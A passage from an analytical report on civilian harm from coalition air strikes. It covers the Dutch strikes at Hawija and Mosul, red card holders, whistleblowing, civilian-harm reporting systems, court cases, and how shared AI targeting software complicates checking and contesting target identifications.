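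The lack of intelligence staff was less of an oversight. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija reports that in October 2014 the director of Dutch military intelligence warned the chief of defence that Dutch officers at the coalition's headquarters could not see the data behind American intelligence. A stronger position would have required dozens of extra posts, several million euros and up to a year. The government had already told parliament how many people it would send. An intelligence specialist did not join the operations centre until mid-2016.

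### Whether more staff would have changed the decision

Denmark sent a red card holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer to Qatar from the start. A Danish officer told the Sorgdrager Commission that when the Danes refused a mission, it was usually because their intelligence officer thought the evidence was too weak. A small ally without a large intelligence service can therefore still judge the quality of the intelligence it receives. A Dutch intelligence officer in the same role might have asked about the few signs of activity at Hawija, or pointed out the housing on a satellite photograph. But nobody on the Dutch side could easily have discovered how much explosive the warehouses held.

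Two Dutch strikes in Mosul, neither reported to have involved AI, suggest that adding a lawyer is not enough. In September 2015, after the Dutch lawyer had moved to Qatar, Dutch aircraft bombed two villas that the coalition had identified as an ISIS headquarters and killed four members of Basim Razzo's family. Treffers writes that the identification relied on 95 minutes of video from three different days. Analysts saw no women or children and watched someone open the gate for cars. Razzo later explained that ISIS forced women to cover themselves and that it was over 40 degrees outside. An officer trained to judge intelligence could have asked how much 95 minutes of video proved about who lived in the villas.

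For the March 2016 strike on the university grounds, the red card holder consulted the lawyer, liaison officers and intelligence staff. The intelligence was 50 days old when the attack took place, and it described two buildings as one target although a wall probably separated them. According to the Defensiestaf, the liaison officers saw no gaps that called for questions, and the target package looked like those for earlier targets. Its inquiry found no procedural errors and advised that future operations take into account how long ago the intelligence was last updated. More people had reviewed this target than the one at Hawija, but they seem to have looked at the same information, as the reviewers of the Minab school did.

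The Dutch government considers the Hawija strike lawful. The commission left whether it was lawful to the courts, where survivors have brought a case. In its response to the commission's report, the Dutch cabinet (Kabinet, 2025) apologised for the civilian deaths and accepted that it had taken more risk than necessary in how it staffed the mission. It also noted that the commission had not concluded that different staffing would have changed the outcome. In January 2026 the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, apologised in Iraq for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence", according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026).

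The most important reform requires a National Approval Authority to consent to every Dutch attack. Previously, an attack could go ahead unless a red card holder stopped it. The authority works with a team that must include at least legal and intelligence expertise. The Dutch already used such a team in 2018, during their second deployment in the campaign. The cabinet wants to place the team where the relevant information and decisions come together, and plans to have targeting specialists in the Netherlands help it judge allied intelligence.

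According to van Dijk and Ollongren, a separate instruction, in force since July 2020, more explicitly directs red card holders to ask about risks to civilians. It addresses the problem in the 2016 Mosul case, where nobody saw a reason to ask because the file looked complete.

The reforms cannot give the Dutch access to intelligence that their allies withhold. The cabinet accepts that some dependence on partners is unavoidable, and that where the team can work depends on which partners will let it in. It has promised to tell parliament before a mission if the Netherlands will have little insight into the intelligence. Parliament could then decide against sending aircraft, but that is a much larger step than refusing one target.

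### When the identification comes from a shared AI system

On a shared platform, an allied officer could learn of a target earlier than the Dutch did at Hawija and could send questions directly to the people who developed the target. But the platform could also show the officer only a location, a label and a ranking, with the supporting information hidden by national restrictions. NATO has not disclosed how much a red card holder can see in its version of Maven.

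The officer first needs to know the sources for the identification and their dates. Software that combines information can make one source look like several. Suppose a model uses a single drone image to label a building a command post, an analyst in another country repeats the label in a report, and the platform counts the report as confirmation. An officer who sees only "two sources" would have more confidence in the identification than the evidence justifies. To prevent this, the platform would have to record the original source of each claim.

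A confidence score helps only if the officer knows what it measures and how often similar flags have been right in that area. The officer needs that local record more than the score, because the same software can be mostly right at the front and mostly wrong in a city.

An update can change what the software flags, so test results for one version may not apply to the next. If an ally has accepted a vehicle as a target and the updated model would no longer flag it, the ally should hear about it before the attack. Someone therefore has to record which version produced each identification and run pending targets through the new one.

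Even when intelligence is secret, a state can usually reveal the date of a record, how many independent sources it has, and whether a person has examined them. The CIA's warning about the neighbourhood in Hawija, for example, concerned houses that anyone could see on a satellite image, but it was in a part of the file that the Dutch apparently did not receive.

The pace of targeting is a harder problem. From May 2015 to June 2016, Dutch aircraft used weapons 1,394 times, or a little over three times a day. If software helped a coalition to offer 1,000 targets in one day, about as many as on the first day of the war with Iran, and ten states shared them equally, each red card holder would have 100 to consider. The first Dutch holder in Qatar worked about 16 hours a day without a day off. A holder working those hours would have less than ten minutes for each target and hardly any time to wait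 for an answer to a question.

A rule that each state must consent before it attacks would protect against hasty attacks, but only by the states that adopt the rule. The coalition could pass delayed targets to the ally least likely to question them. To prevent this, the platform could keep any unanswered factual question attached to the target and show it to every state that considers accepting the target.

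### Refusing an order

Soldiers have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. Under the Rome Statute, following orders is a defense to a war crime only if the person had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. In the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order, an Israeli court said that a "black flag" flies over it. The ruling came after border police at Kafr Qasim in 1956 killed nearly 50 Arab villagers who were returning from work and did not know about a new curfew.

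An order based on a plausible mistake is not obviously unlawful. If a pilot's orders describe a hospital as an ammunition depot, the order to bomb it appears lawful. The more convincing the false target file, the weaker the pilot's grounds for refusing. American military law also presumes that orders are lawful, and those who disobey do so at their own risk. A confidence score or a list of approvals would make it still harder to persuade a court that the mistake had been obvious.

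The duty works better when the illegality is clear from the order itself. An officer told to approve names without checking them, or to ignore a known hospital, has much stronger grounds for refusing. For most doubts, though, a soldier does better to ask for confirmation, which is not disobedience. The rules for a mission may also allow a crew to abort if civilians appear. A red card holder can decline a target without disobeying an order, because the coalition's commander has no authority over national decisions.

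Soldiers' rights to refuse also differ between allies. In 2003 the German major Florian Pfaff refused to continue working on a military software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the constitution protected his decision of conscience. Many other countries would probably not have protected him. Officers from different states who share the same doubt about a program can therefore face very different risks if they stop using it, even when they work in the same headquarters.

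### Reporting a doubt outside the chain of command

Personnel who cannot persuade their superiors may be able to report their concerns to someone else. The Pentagon requires its staff to report possible violations of the law of war and lets them go to a military lawyer or an inspector general instead of their commander. US law forbids retaliation against service members who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress. A 2019 European Union directive protects many whistleblowers, but it leaves national security to the member states and does not override the rules on classified information.

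These channels are usually too slow to stop an attack. They also deal mainly with illegality or serious misconduct, and an analyst who thinks a label is wrong may not suspect anyone of breaking a rule. The protection a person's own state offers may be of little use if the record belongs to another state.

One of the best-known cases began in the same operations centre in Qatar. On 18 March 2019, an American strike near the Syrian town of Baghuz killed dozens of people. No use of AI was reported. In November 2021 the New York Times reported that Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the centre, had ordered the video preserved and told superiors that the strike might be a war crime. When this had no effect, Korsak went to military investigators, the Pentagon's inspector general and finally a Senate committee. An evaluator in the inspector general's office who pressed the case lost his job. In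 2022 the Pentagon concluded that nobody had broken the law of war, though it criticised how the military had handled its inquiries. Korsak had the right to complain to all the bodies he approached, but only press coverage led to a new investigation.

People who go to the press can be sent to prison. In 2021 an American court sentenced Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to 45 months for leaking documents on drone strikes.

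Civil aviation has a system better suited to honest mistakes. American pilots and controllers can report errors and near misses to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation authority generally does not penalise them for unintentional violations they report promptly. With a similar programme for targeting, staff could report that a record looks ten years old without having to accuse a colleague. The repository in the Senate committee's draft defence bill could serve this purpose for AI systems, but allied officers would need access to it, and somebody would have to handle urgent reports within hours.

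### Why commanders limit late objections

Commanders have good reasons to want objections early. A large air attack depends on tankers, escorts and aircraft from several countries, so a delay for one crew can leave another exposed or short of fuel. Troops under fire may need help within minutes. A target can move, and an enemy who notices a drone circling for another check may leave. People who object can also be wrong, and if their objection stops an attack on a bomb factory, its bombs may kill civilians elsewhere.

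However, the consequences of waiting vary greatly. Changing the time of the Hawija attack required a new tanker schedule. Waiting a few more days to find out who lived in the zone would have given ISIS more time to send out car bombs, which it was then using in the fighting around Iraq's largest oil refinery. That was a weak reason to hurry, because the coalition had already watched the site for almost half a year and had assessed that destroying the factory would only "moderately degrade" the group's ability to make such bombs.

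A commander can reasonably set a deadline for objections that states could have raised earlier, such as those based on limits in their mandates, but not for objections based on new facts about the target, because humanitarian law requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A workable rule would let any participant pause an attack on a fixed site by giving a specific factual reason, such as a playground on a recent image, and would require the commander to answer it in writing before going ahead. For an aircraft or a missile launcher that may be gone in minutes, the commander would have to collect objections while staff are still choosing the identification criteria.

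## How affected civilians can report a wrong identification

Analysts, lawyers and pilots can question an identification before an attack because they work inside the operation. A family whose home is on a target list usually doesn't find out until the home is bombed. To report the deaths to the armed forces responsible, survivors must first work out which forces those were.

Hospitals and aid organisations have a limited chance to act earlier. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 3000.17 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) tells American commands to consider suggestions for their no-strike lists from such organisations, among others. An aid group could send the coordinates of a new clinic, for example. This protects a place only if somebody has registered it and staff pass the information to the people who choose targets. A family in an ordinary block of flats has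 no comparable way to register its home.

### The path of a report through the American system

The instruction covers nearly all American operations that involve force, including those with allies. Regional commands such as Central Command must have a civilian harm assessment cell, a staff that collects reports and checks them. A report goes through these steps:

1. Anyone may send a report, including relatives, journalists, aid groups and allied governments. Commands must offer the public a way to do so, including one on the internet.
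2. The cell needs a date, a time, a specific location, and some indication that harm occurred and that an American operation may have caused it. If something is missing, the cell should ask the sender where practicable.
3. Staff compare the report with other reports and with the military's own record of its operations. If they find no American operation that fits, they may recommend closing the case.
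4. Otherwise, people who took no direct part in the operation assess the report, using all reasonably available information from inside and outside the government.
5. The commander, or someone the commander appoints, approves the result or sends it back.
6. The command publishes its results at least once a quarter, unless one of several exceptions applies.

Assessors must decide whether the operation "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. This standard is fairly easy to meet. They need only have reason to believe the operation killed or injured civilians, and no stronger reason to believe otherwise. They do not need images to conclude this, and a positive finding does not mean that anyone broke the law.

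However, the standard concerns casualties, while a survivor may want to know why the military thought the house was a headquarters. Assessors should document the causes of the harm and may discover a wrong identification that way, but they can also confirm the deaths without checking whether the building was identified correctly. If the military bombs a house by mistake and nobody is hurt, there may be no assessment, because each commander decides which reports of property damage deserve one.

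The closest thing to an appeal is a rule that a command must reopen a case or start an investigation if new information could change the result or other serious doubts emerge. But the command that carried out the attack normally decides whether the new information is good enough. The instruction also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a family that sends more evidence cannot compel an answer.

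### American staff cuts and the remaining legal duties

The civilian-protection programme that was supposed to run this system has lost most of its staff. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, published in August 2026, reports that it shrank from a little under 200 people to around two dozen, some of them part-time, before the war with Iran. In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth offered senior commanders three options: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the first option, and two declined all three.

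Central Command asked to keep its 16 civilian-harm staff and said it needed at least nine. It warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, but it was left with one person. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relays reporting by The Intercept, puts the number before the cuts at ten, but both accounts agree that one person remained.

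*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff and studies past incidents, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the Minab school. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records. The instruction had called for a shared database to hold every assessment in a standard form and accept information from the public.

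Southern Command, which directs American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, told Airwars that it did not have the infrastructure to handle reports of civilian casualties, according to Truthout. The Pentagon explained the cuts by saying that it is reviewing the structure of these offices and moving their work into the combatant commands, according to a Politico report relayed by natoaktual.cz. That could bring the work closer to the people who plan attacks, though it is hard to see how it could do so at Central Command with one person.

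The programme may be partly restored. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, proposed restoring it with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported the proposal, according to ProPublica. In August it was still a proposal.

The legal duties have changed much less than the staffing. In July 2026 the Pentagon still listed the 2023 instruction on its web page *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response*. A defence secretary can rewrite the instruction, but only Congress can repeal the laws behind it. Those laws require the Pentagon to have a public way to receive allegations, to report civilian casualties to Congress every year and to operate the centre. The annual report still appears, but its latest count leaves out deaths from the strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

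None of these laws sets a minimum number of staff, though staffing greatly affects how long a family waits. Suppose, using invented figures, that a campaign leads to 300 reports and each takes 40 hours to assess properly. Nine people, each working 1,800 hours a year, could finish in about nine months, while one person would need more than six and a half years.

### Dutch, British and NATO arrangements

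The Dutch defence ministry opened its own reporting point in 2024. The minister's letter announcing it, *Nederlandse deelname aan vredesmissies* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2024), describes it as a desk for aid and campaign groups, victims and relatives, though others may use it too. People can report suspected civilian casualties or serious damage from past or current operations. The reporting point is also the ministry's central register of known cases.

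Before joining a future coalition, the Netherlands intends to press for a shared coalition reporting point, which could spare survivors from having to find out whose aircraft bombed them. If somebody writes to the Dutch instead, the defence ministry will handle the report in close contact with the coalition's staff. Under the proposal *Voorstel Procedure informeren Tweede Kamer bij vermoeden van burgerslachtoffers tgv Nederlandse wapeninzet*, the ministry would tell parliament within a week that it had opened an investigation and give it the outcome within a month of finishing. In a paper for the Dutch parliament, Airwars welcomed the reporting point but wrote that questions remained about how the ministry would process reports.

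British practice is far less developed. The Ministry of Defence recently acknowledged that it has no protocols for tracking or investigating civilian harm because it has seen no evidence of such harm, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*. Without such protocols, the ministry is unlikely to find much evidence. In 2018 Britain acknowledged that one of its drones had killed a civilian in Syria, which for many years was the only civilian death it admitted in the campaign against ISIS.

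NATO has no publicly known standing office where civilians can report harm. In Afghanistan, where it had troops on the ground, NATO set up a cell in 2008 to track civilian casualties. In Libya in 2011, it had aircraft but no ground force, and a UN commission later visited strike sites and found that NATO strikes had killed 60 civilians.

| System | Where a report goes | Test | Who learns the result | If the family disagrees |
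|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The regional command | More likely than not | The public, with exceptions | Send new evidence to the same command |
| Netherlands | The defence ministry, or a coalition point if there is one | An estimate of likelihood; method unclear | Parliament | Write again, or go to court |
| Britain | The defence ministry, which has no protocol for it | None known | No fixed rule known | Go to court |
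| NATO | Depends on the operation | Depends on the operation | Depends on the operation | Approach the states involved |

### The strike on a block of flats in Mosul

In a coalition, a report can reach the headquarters in charge but not the state that dropped the bomb. This happened after the Dutch air strike in Mosul on 22 March 2016, which had no reported use of AI. The Dutch Defence Staff (Defensiestaf) reconstructed the case in detail.

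ISIS held the city at the time. The coalition's target file described two adjoining buildings at the university as a single headquarters, used only by ISIS, with guards controlling access. The intelligence and the estimate that an attack would harm no civilians both dated from 1 February. Seven weeks later, two Dutch F-16s bombed one of the buildings and another coalition member bombed the other.

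The building the Dutch hit was housing for university staff. It very probably stood outside the campus, behind a wall that separated it from its twin building. The upper floors overhung the wall, and shadows made it impossible to confirm from satellite images alone that the wall was there. Families of ISIS members had probably lived in the building for short periods, but it was probably never a headquarters.

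Most of the original residents had left by March. Two families remained until 19 March, when air strikes hit other university buildings nearby. They then slept at relatives' homes, because most attacks came at night, and returned during the day to clear up broken glass and stop others from taking over their flats. On 22 March they were moving out their belongings. The bombs struck shortly after noon and very probably killed everyone inside: two men, four women and a three-year-old child.

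The pilots saw no harm to civilians, and coalition staff who studied aerial images the next day reported none. In 2017 Airwars told Central Command that the strike might have killed civilians. Central Command judged the claim "non-credible" and did not inform the Netherlands, because the coalition did not usually pass on reports it had rejected. The Dutch defence ministry learned of the deaths in March 2023 from journalists at NRC, NOS and Nieuwsuur, who had gone to Mosul and spoken to relatives and neighbours.

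The ministry began an inquiry at once. In the summer of 2024 its investigators travelled to Iraq with the public prosecution service. They could spend only a few hours in Mosul for safety reasons, so they interviewed nine witnesses and relatives in Erbil. They also obtained rental contracts, death certificates and photographs of the wall. Brekelmans (2025) told parliament in *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* that the prosecutors agreed on the probable death toll and found no sign of a crime by Dutch personnel. The prosecutors also reported limits on what they could get from coalition partners. One partner said it could share its video of the strike next door only through a formal request for legal assistance.

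On 25 March 2026, ten years and three days after the attack, the Dutch government apologised and offered the relatives a voluntary payment. Their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, had held the state liable in 2023. Some relatives told the investigators they did not want money, and several wanted a clear account of what had happened or a trial of those who had ordered the attack.

The identification also continued to harm people after the bombing. One survivor said that people assumed his family belonged to ISIS because the coalition had bombed their home. Proving otherwise took time, and meanwhile he had trouble with an inheritance, a compensation claim and a promotion. Two relatives said they had suffered burns while searching the building. The ministry could not confirm this and did not count them as direct casualties. Just Security criticises that decision because the Netherlands has promised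 to also consider indirect harm.

### How a correct report became "non-credible"

Central Command's published reason in July 2017 was that it had too little evidence to establish whether there had been civilian casualties. According to an internal record released in 2021, neither the video from the aircraft nor the damage assessment had shown any. The Dutch minister's letter of March 2026, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026), reports that Central Command had also relied on information that only ISIS members could enter the building.

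That information came from the same intelligence that had made the building a target. Central Command in effect used the identification to reject evidence that the identification was wrong. If that is acceptable, no report of this kind can succeed, because the military always concludes that a target is hostile before attacking it.

The Dutch sent Central Command the journalists' findings, the prosecutors' conclusions and the main results of their own inquiry, and asked it to reconsider. Central Command replied in September 2025 that it was still "more likely than not that civilian casualties did not result" from the strike. It said it had considered the new information but did not explain why its conclusion was unchanged, and it had not answered the investigators' follow-up questions by the time they finished their report.

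The finding is hard to defend under the 2023 instruction, based on the public evidence. Rental contracts, death certificates and consistent testimony all give reason to believe that civilians died. The opposing evidence consists of aerial images and a description of the building from seven weeks before the attack. Central Command may hold intelligence it cannot publish, but the classified documents it sent the Dutch investigators gave them no new insight into the casualties.

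The Defensiestaf concluded that the ministry could have investigated years earlier if it had known about the Airwars report. It recommended that future partners tell the Netherlands about every allegation against Dutch forces, whatever they think of it. The ministry has begun exploratory talks about this in an international contact group on civilian harm. The United States co-founded what appears to be the same group but sent no delegation to its September 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

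### Lawful then, not a legitimate target now

The Defensiestaf judged that the building was a legitimate target on the information available in March 2016, but not on the information available now. The first judgement determines whether anyone deserves blame, and the second determines whether the record is accurate and whether the families were right. If Central Command had separated the two judgements, it could have accepted that civilians died without admitting that anyone had acted unlawfully. The Dutch minister did this, and gave the second judgement as a reason for offering payment.

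The first judgement is more debatable. It rests partly on seven weeks being within the coalition's maximum age for intelligence, a limit that is still secret. But the investigators called such a long limit vulnerable for a building that counts as a target because of how people use it. A block of flats can change occupants in a day, especially in a city under bombardment, whereas a missile base is likely to remain one. They thought the Netherlands should have considered this earlier and perhaps set its own conditions. A court could ask whether another look at the building had been feasible in those seven weeks. The investigators, who worked for the ministry whose attack they were judging, could not establish whether another look would have changed the decision.

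### Why aerial images miss deaths

The last phase of the targeting cycle includes a battle damage assessment. In the campaign against ISIS, pilots first reviewed where their bombs had landed and whether the enemy could still use the target, and sent a report to the operations centre in Qatar within hours. Staff there then examined further images, often from a drone, and wrote the final assessment.

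This method works fairly well for answering its main question. An observer can see a collapsed roof from the air but not the people under it. In Mosul, parts of the building's third and fourth floors sank and rubble buried the stairwell, but the building remained standing, so nobody could have counted the dead from above.

Officers checking for collateral damage can also miss a wrong identification, because they look for harm around the target, such as a damaged mosque next door. The seven people in Mosul died inside the target. The Defensiestaf points out that their deaths were not collateral damage, because the building should never have been a target. On video, a strike that goes exactly as planned looks much the same whether the bombs hit a block of flats or a headquarters.

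One figure often cited for this argument is that video assessments from the air missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases in which investigators on the ground later found them. Just Security quotes it from "one internal U.S. review" but does not name the review or give its date. Without the original, readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the 21 cases. Ground investigations are most likely when someone already suspects that the video missed something, so video may fail less often than the figure suggests. The sample is also small, so the true share could plausibly be from about 70 to 99 per cent.

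Even the lower end of that range would make a clean video weak evidence. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a report of deaths is true, and then watches a video that shows no casualties. If *m* is the share of real cases that video misses, and video never shows casualties where there were none, then

chance that the report is true after a clean video = *m* / (*m* + 1).

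If video misses 19 in 21 cases, finding nothing on it lowers the chance that a report is true only from 50 to about 47.5 per cent. If video misses 70 per cent of cases, the chance falls to about 41 per cent. The video should not settle the matter in either case, yet it was one of the main grounds for rejecting the report from Mosul.

Other evidence is often easy to collect. Facebook posts had reported two of the victims' deaths, and the university had announced another on its website. Investigators might have found such posts in 2017 if they had searched in Arabic. The Defensiestaf recommends considering routine checks of local media after future attacks, and the ministry is looking into it. Airwars says its referrals prompted more than 70 per cent of the coalition's investigations into civilian harm. This self-reported figure does not show how many of the reports proved correct, but it suggests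 that the coalition found relatively few cases by itself.

### What survivors can contest, and what AI adds

The families in Mosul met hardly any of the four conditions for a workable challenge. They could not see the target file and knew only that somebody had bombed their home. In principle, they could send information to Central Command, but they had no right to a decision or an explanation. Airwars' report on the strike reached the headquarters in charge, which could have changed the finding, but not the Dutch, who could have investigated and apologised.

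Software makes it even harder to find out why someone was identified as a threat. Suppose a program marks a flat as a militant's home because of a phone that the militant sold months ago. If the new owner's relatives knew this, they could prove when he bought the phone. Without knowing it, they can only offer general evidence that he was a civilian, such as a work contract or a neighbour's statement, which does not address the mistake. They also have no way to find out whether a program was involved. Even the US military may be unable to tell them, since it does not know which of its strikes used AI.

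The assessor may not find out either. The 2023 instruction requires commands to keep data on every case, such as the date, place, type of operation, units and outcome. The list does not mention software, so each case looks like an isolated accident. If the list included the program, its version and the sources behind its output, one family's report could lead to other people whom the program had marked for the same reason.

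AI could also help survivors by translating reports, recognising duplicates and matching vague locations with a list of strikes much faster than a person can. This would be valuable for a command with one staff member. Turse reports that the Pentagon's protection centre has developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Military personnel also use Maven to assess where civilians are, according to Truthout. A defence official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* claimed that Maven offers a "better layer of protection", but the Pentagon has published no results to support this.

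Like a program that checks targets before an attack, such an assistant needs independent sources, in this case local news and death notices. If it mainly consulted the targeting database, it would repeat Central Command's mistake in Mosul.

### The case for secrecy and for filtering claims

Armed forces have serious reasons not to show survivors the grounds for an identification. If enemy fighters learn that the military located a house through a phone, they will change their phones. If they learn that a neighbour provided the information, they may kill the neighbour. An opponent who collects many small disclosures may also learn how the whole system works. The 2023 instruction lets commanders withhold information for such reasons and to protect confidential sources, people's privacy or an investigation in progress.

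They also need to filter claims. Several air forces may be bombing the same city, an armed group may invent deaths or describe its dead fighters as civilians, and many reports are duplicates or lack a usable location. Honest reports can also contain errors. Airwars at first recorded eight to eleven deaths in the Mosul strike, while all the witnesses the Dutch spoke to knew of seven. If every report led to a full investigation, the staff would have less time for the strong ones.

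These arguments support some restrictions much better than others. Requiring a date and a place filters out reports that nobody could check, and survivors can usually provide both. It is harder to justify requiring that deaths appear on aerial video, because this excludes true reports along with false ones. Staff who take up a false report lose some working days, but if they reject a true one, the wrong label may remain in the database, where it could lead to another attack.

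Secrecy usually becomes less important with time and rarely has to cover everything. The Dutch ministry published 53 pages on the Mosul strike with names and operational details blacked out, and readers can still follow how the mistake happened. A command could at least tell a family whether it attacked the building, what it thought the building was, and how old its information was. Where even that is too sensitive, a security-cleared reviewer from outside the command could read the file on the family's behalf.

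Secrecy is an especially poor reason for keeping an allegation from an ally. The Dutch officers had seen the target package before the attack, and Dutch pilots had dropped the bombs, so Central Command would have revealed hardly anything by forwarding the Airwars report to the Dutch in 2017.

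## What courts, inquiries and compensation can compel

If Central Command rejects a family's report, the family can still turn to people outside the armed forces, such as a judge, a prosecutor, a member of parliament or a UN investigator. Some can force a government to hand over documents or money, while others can only publish an opinion. The table gives their usual powers, which vary between countries.

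| Forum | Order disclosure | Find the attack illegal | Punish | Award money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil court | Yes, within secrecy rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Criminal court | Yes | Only when deciding a person's guilt | Yes | Sometimes |
| European Court of Human Rights | It can hold a refusal against the state | Yes | No | Yes |
| International Criminal Court | From member states | Only when deciding a person's guilt | Yes | After a conviction |
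| UN fact-finding mission | No | As an opinion | No | No |
| Commission appointed by a minister | Usually not | As an opinion | No | No |
| Parliament | Yes, if a majority agrees | As a political judgement | It can remove a minister | It can vote funds |

### The houses at Chora

The most useful judgment for someone contesting an identification came from a Dutch court in 2022. It concerned a battle in Afghanistan with no reported use of AI. On 16 June 2007, a large Taliban force attacked the Chora valley, where Dutch troops served under NATO. That night, F-16s bombed several walled family compounds, known as qualas. Eighteen people from four families died at quala 4131, according to Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims*.

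Survivors and relatives sued the Dutch state for damages and said that the Taliban had not used their home. The district court in The Hague (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2022) asked whether a reasonable commander could have considered the house a military objective on the information available that night, and it expected the state to show what that information was. It did not decide whether the Taliban had used the house.

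*Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (Zwanenburg, 2022) reports that the state could show very little. Dutch troops had seen enemy fighters around the house about 20 hours before the bombing, and someone had fired from near it about 15 hours before. The court thought both events were too old to justify the attack, and neither showed that anyone had fired from the house itself. Two later incidents took place 400 and 800 metres away.

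Before the attack, a military controller had confirmed that the pilot was aiming at quala 4131. The court treated this as a check that the pilot had the right building, which did not show who was using it. The state then argued that there must have been intelligence about Taliban fighters in the house, although nobody had recorded it. The court found this too vague and ruled that the bombing was unlawful.

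The Dutch defence ministry, the UN mission in Afghanistan, the Afghan human rights commission and NATO's leadership had all concluded earlier that the Dutch forces acted lawfully. Dutch prosecutors therefore saw no need to investigate further. The civil court ruled differently mainly because it made the state justify the identification.

### Why the burden of proof matters for AI

Suppose a program marks a house as a command post by combining 40 weak signals. By the time the family sues, the supplier has replaced the model three times, and nobody has kept the old version or its inputs. Neither side can now show why the program marked the house, so whichever side has to prove that the identification was unfounded or well founded will lose.

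The rule also affects what armed forces do before anyone sues. Where the claimant has the burden of proof, a missing log helps the state, so a defence ministry has little legal reason to keep one. The Chora ruling gives the ministry a reason to keep logs. Under the same test, the state would need to show what the officer saw on the screen, how old the sources were, and what else the officer checked. It would not need to explain a model's internal calculations, because the court asks only what a reasonable commander could have concluded.

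Zwanenburg objects that the ruling places a heavy burden on the state and leaves unclear which information soldiers must record during combat. This objection is fair for a platoon under fire in 2007 but less persuasive for software, which can save its inputs and outputs without effort from the soldier.

The records may have to be kept for a long time. Dutch law gives victims five years to make a claim, starting when they know about both the damage and who may be responsible. If the relatives of the people killed in Mosul in 2016 first learned of the Dutch role from journalists in 2023, they would have until 2028 to make a claim, 12 years after the attack.

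The ruling comes from a lower court in one country and has limits as a precedent. The judges stressed that they had not found the house to be civilian or the bombing to be a war crime, and Just Security notes that the state had not argued that secrecy prevented it from revealing its intelligence. In February 2023 the government announced that it would not appeal and would pay damages. The families won a declaration and money, but they still do not know why their home was targeted.

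### The Hawija lawsuit

The lawsuit over the bombing of the ISIS bomb factory in Hawija raises the question of secrecy that Chora left open, although there was no reported use of AI in the bombing. Survivors and relatives sued the Netherlands in February 2022. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands* gives both 11 and 25 as the number of claimants. The claimants accept that the factory was a military target, but argue that the Dutch took an unacceptable risk with the people living around it.

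Several claimants testified in The Hague in October 2023. The state replied that planners had carefully studied civilian movements in the area and had estimated only a small risk of damage to a neighbouring building. It said it could not give the court the target file or the estimates from earlier attacks because most of this was classified information belonging to the United States, according to PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*.

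On 17 January 2024 the court ordered the state to explain its position further and to provide documents. Different judges were to decide whether the state had good reasons to withhold material. If they accept the state's reasons, the final judgment may rest on incomplete evidence about the attack.

The outcome will matter to every country that relies on allied intelligence. If the court follows the reasoning in Chora, the Netherlands will bear the consequences of being unable to prove its case. If the court instead accepts an ally's secrecy as an excuse, a state could defeat such claims by leaving the evidence with its ally. PAX argues that the Netherlands should no longer be able to shift responsibility to its allies. A small state could answer that it has no right to publish American documents and might lose access to intelligence that protects civilians if it did. Judges could reduce this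 conflict by reading the files in private, but only if the United States lets the Dutch hand them over.

The official inquiry gave the claimants some help. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, the Sorgdrager Commission found in January 2025 that, contrary to earlier assertions, no legal adviser had been consulted before the decision to bomb and no experts had analysed the risk of secondary explosions. But the commission depended on the defence ministry to find its own records. The ministry told the commission that a Dutch F-16's video of the damage, filmed the next morning, had been overwritten, then found it in its archives after the newspaper de Volkskrant asked about it. Members of parliament discussed the episode in a June 2026 debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*, and one of them said that a separate inquiry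 had found no deliberate cover-up.

The lawsuit was still running at the end of August 2026, four and a half years after it began. The ministry says it is waiting for the court's ruling.

### Why many claims never reach a ruling

Survivors can seldom choose the country in which they sue, because state immunity normally bars one country's courts from judging another country for what its armed forces did. The International Court of Justice upheld this rule in 2012 even for Nazi war crimes, ruling that Italian courts could not hear damages claims against Germany. A family from Minab therefore cannot sue the United States in The Hague.

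American courts are hardly more accessible. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence, but it excludes claims that arise in a foreign country or from wartime combat. A separate law allows the military to pay for damage its personnel cause abroad, for example in road accidents, but it also excludes combat.

Some judges refuse to examine whether a military target was correctly identified. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Khartoum in an attack with no reported use of AI. President Clinton linked the factory to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons, but its owners said it made medicines. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the owners' case because it considered the choice of a military target a political question that courts may not decide. The owners knew who had ordered the attack, but no court examined whether the identification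 was right.

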